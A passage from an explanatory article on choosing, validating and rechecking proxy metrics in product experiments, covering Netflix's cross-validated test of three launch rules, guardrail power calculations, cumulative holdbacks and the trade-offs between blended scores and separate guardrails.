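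Analysts can also estimate the noise covariance within each experiment and adjust for it. Tripuraneni and colleagues prefer this method because it avoids splitting the data and gives more weight to precise experiments. Neither method helps if future experiments differ from past ones. For example, a relationship learned from changes to notifications may not hold for changes to a ranking model.

### Netflix's test of three launch rules

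A team can avoid estimating these relationships by asking which decision rule would have worked best. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, define a decision rule as a standard procedure for using an experiment's results to choose what to launch. They judge a rule by the total gain in the north star it would have produced across past experiments.

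Applying the rule to old experiments and adding up the winners' measured gains overstates the total gain, because a version can win partly by luck and its measured gain includes that luck. Shared noise makes the overstatement worse, since a group with lucky proxy results tends to have lucky north star results too. In one simulated setting, the true effects on a good proxy and the north star have a correlation of 0.8 and each group has a million users, yet this method still gives twice the true gain on average.

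Their solution extends the idea of splitting. They divide each experiment's users into, say, ten parts, apply the rule to nine of them, and measure the winner's effect on the north star in the tenth. They repeat this with each part in turn and average the results. The estimate is slightly pessimistic because the rule has less data than it would in a real decision, but using more parts reduces this bias.

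Chou and colleagues used the method on 123 Netflix tests of changes meant to increase engagement. They compared three rules:

- launch the version with the largest significant gain in the existing proxy
- launch the version with the largest significant gain in a new proxy
- launch the version with the largest gain in the new proxy, provided that either proxy shows a significant gain

In the obvious calculation, the rule that accepts either proxy looked far better than the rule that uses only the new proxy. With cross-validation, the two rules looked about equally good, and both beat the existing rule. Chou and colleagues estimated that accepting either proxy would have raised the total gain by about 33 per cent, and Netflix adopted that rule.

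The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the improvement was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Adopting the rule was still reasonable, because it was easy to implement and the alternative was to keep one that appeared worse. But Netflix had developed the new proxy by studying past experiments, so results from tests run after its adoption would be stronger evidence.

### When to pay for measuring the goal

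Sometimes a company can measure the goal, but only at a high cost. Neth suggests comparing that cost with the ideal proxy loss, which is the highest attainable value minus the value reached by fully optimising the proxy. If the cost is lower than this loss, measuring the goal is better than optimising the proxy.

In the earlier example of a budget split between a smooth app and good films, the best possible value was 6.64 and the proxy's optimum was worth 4.25, so the ideal proxy loss is about 2.4. If measuring film quality and finding the best split used up the equivalent of 1 unit of value, the service would end up with 5.64, which is still more than 4.25.

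The service could instead leave everything alone, or raise smoothness only as far as it can without letting film quality fall. The value of these options depends on the service's starting levels of smoothness and quality.

| Choice | Starting at (3, 3) | Starting at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 6 | 4 |
| Optimise the proxy fully | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Optimise the proxy without letting quality fall | 6.58 | 6 |
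| Measure quality at a cost of 1 and find the best budget | 5.64 | 5.64 |

Starting at (3, 3), the service would do better to change nothing than to pay for the measurement. Protecting film quality is the best choice from either starting point. It also requires much less information than full measurement, because the service only has to notice whether quality has fallen and doesn't need to know how much quality is worth compared with smoothness. Full measurement would be better only if it cost less than about 0.06 from (3, 3) or 0.64 from (2, 2).

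A real service can't fill in such a table exactly, because calculating the loss requires the true value, which is hard to measure. It could make a rough estimate by measuring the goal thoroughly in a small sample before deciding whether to do so routinely.

### Guardrails

A guardrail is a metric that must not get worse, like film quality in the example. A team might launch a recommender only if it raises viewing without increasing crashes or calls to customer service. Guardrails address the danger of optimisation taking resources from whatever the proxy leaves out, but they protect only what the team thought to measure.

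Guardrails are also weaker than they look if they only require that no significant decline appear, because a small experiment would miss all but large declines. Even with groups of 100,000 members, the retention test described earlier would detect a drop of 0.1 percentage points only about 12 per cent of the time, so the harmful change would usually pass.

Under a stricter rule, a change passes only if the data rule out a decline larger than a stated limit. With 100,000 members in each group and 90 per cent renewing, the 95 per cent interval extends about 0.26 points either side of the estimate. If the limit is a drop of 0.5 points, a harmless change passes about 96 per cent of the time, and a change that lowers renewals by 0.5 points passes 2.5 per cent of the time. Most drops of 0.1 points would still pass, but the managers would have decided in advance how large a loss to risk.

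### A few long experiments

To validate a proxy for long-term results, a team needs some long-term results. According to Sigerson and colleagues, participants in their workshop broadly agreed that even a few long experiments are very useful for this. Learning a new proxy from experiments alone takes many more experiments, at least as many as the proxy has components.

Spotify often keeps a tenth of users on the old version for several weeks after a launch. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, a post on the website of Spotify's experimentation product, Schultzberg writes that this lets the company measure retention at, for example, six weeks. Researchers at Google recommend a cumulative holdback, which withholds from one group of users every launch that a team made using the same proxy. Such holdbacks have revealed launches with small negative effects.

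A cumulative holdback can detect benefits that no single test could. Suppose 20 launches each raise renewals by 0.05 percentage points from a base of 90 per cent. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting any one of these gains would take 5.76 million members in each group. If the effects add up, the launches together raise renewals by one percentage point, and detecting that takes only 14,400 members in each group. However, a disappointing total doesn't show which launches failed.

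### Rechecking and stopping

A proxy that passed validation can fail once teams start to aim at it. Schultzberg gives the example of liked songs. A like is a good sign of retention when users give it because they found music they want to hear again. If designers enlarge or animate the button, likes go up without anyone finding better music. He reports seeing changes that raised a proxy by 20 per cent while the north star metric barely moved, though he doesn't give the retention figures.

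He advises teams to design for the long-term outcome and to use the proxy only to check whether a change is working. The advice is sound but hard to enforce, because companies often judge teams on quarterly metrics, and the long-term data may arrive after a team has moved on. Rechecking the proxy regularly depends less on self-restraint. Google's researchers refit their proxy every five to six months, using recent experiments. A team could also compare experiments from before and after the metric became a target. If the same gain in likes now comes with a smaller gain in retention, the proxy has weakened.

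Neth considers a simple stopping rule in which people build the best available proxy, optimise it until true value starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. The rule assumes people can tell whether true value is rising or falling, even if they can't say by how much. It limits the damage but doesn't guarantee an improvement, since value may fall from the start.

How well this works depends on how soon the service notices a problem. In the budget example, a service that starts at (3, 3) should stop when smoothness reaches 3.58, because any further gain in smoothness lowers film quality. A service that learns about quality once a year could go well past that point before it stops. It therefore makes sense to limit how far a proxy may move between checks on the goal. It also makes sense to agree beforehand on what result would stop the work, because a team with a rising proxy will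 have reasons to explain away a bad retention figure.

### One metric or several

Practitioners disagree about whether a single metric should decide launches. If a company combines its metrics into one number, it has to settle its trade-offs before it sees the results, and teams can't choose whichever metric happened to rise. A combined metric can also account for overlap between proxies. If two proxies carry nearly the same information, the method used by Tripuraneni and colleagues avoids giving both a large weight.

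Schultzberg prefers several proxies because a team is unlikely to inflate one without hurting another if they are different enough. He adds that a combined score can hide the inflation of a single proxy. For example, a model that predicts how much a customer will eventually be worth may depend heavily on likes, so a team can raise the prediction by raising likes alone. He recommends showing teams the score's components and being suspicious when only one moves.

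Neth points out that even a set of proxies can miss something that nobody can measure. More metrics also mean more false alarms. If each of ten independent guardrail metrics blocks 5 per cent of harmless changes, together they block about 40 per cent.

A single blended score works well for deciding whether a change brings enough benefit, because benefits have to be traded off against one another. Separate guardrails are better for serious harms, because a large gain elsewhere could hide them in the blended score. A company can use both if it keeps the list of guardrails short.

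### Simple or elaborate surrogates

Opinions also differ on how complicated a prediction of long-term effects should be. A surrogate index can combine dozens of early outcomes, and a flexible model with many variables is more likely to account for differences between users that would otherwise bias the prediction. But most of the participants Sigerson and colleagues consulted preferred simple surrogates, often just the early effect on the long-term metric itself. Managers want to know why a prediction changed, and they lose trust in a model that nobody can explain.

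The participants mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decisions as the long-term outcome. Sigerson and colleagues note that this may be an easier standard to meet than predicting the size of the effect. A simple surrogate could be accurate enough for deciding whether to launch a recommender but too inaccurate for deciding how much to spend on it.

The participants also named cases where a simple surrogate may fail. Monthly active users has no obvious short-term version for a two-week test. Early revenue is a poor guide when a company can raise it at the expense of engagement, and any early results may mislead when the product is new or has changed radically. A more complex model may then be worth using, even though it is less clear. A team can check by testing the surrogate and the model on past experiments, with the users split so that chance doesn't give the more flexible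 model an advantage.
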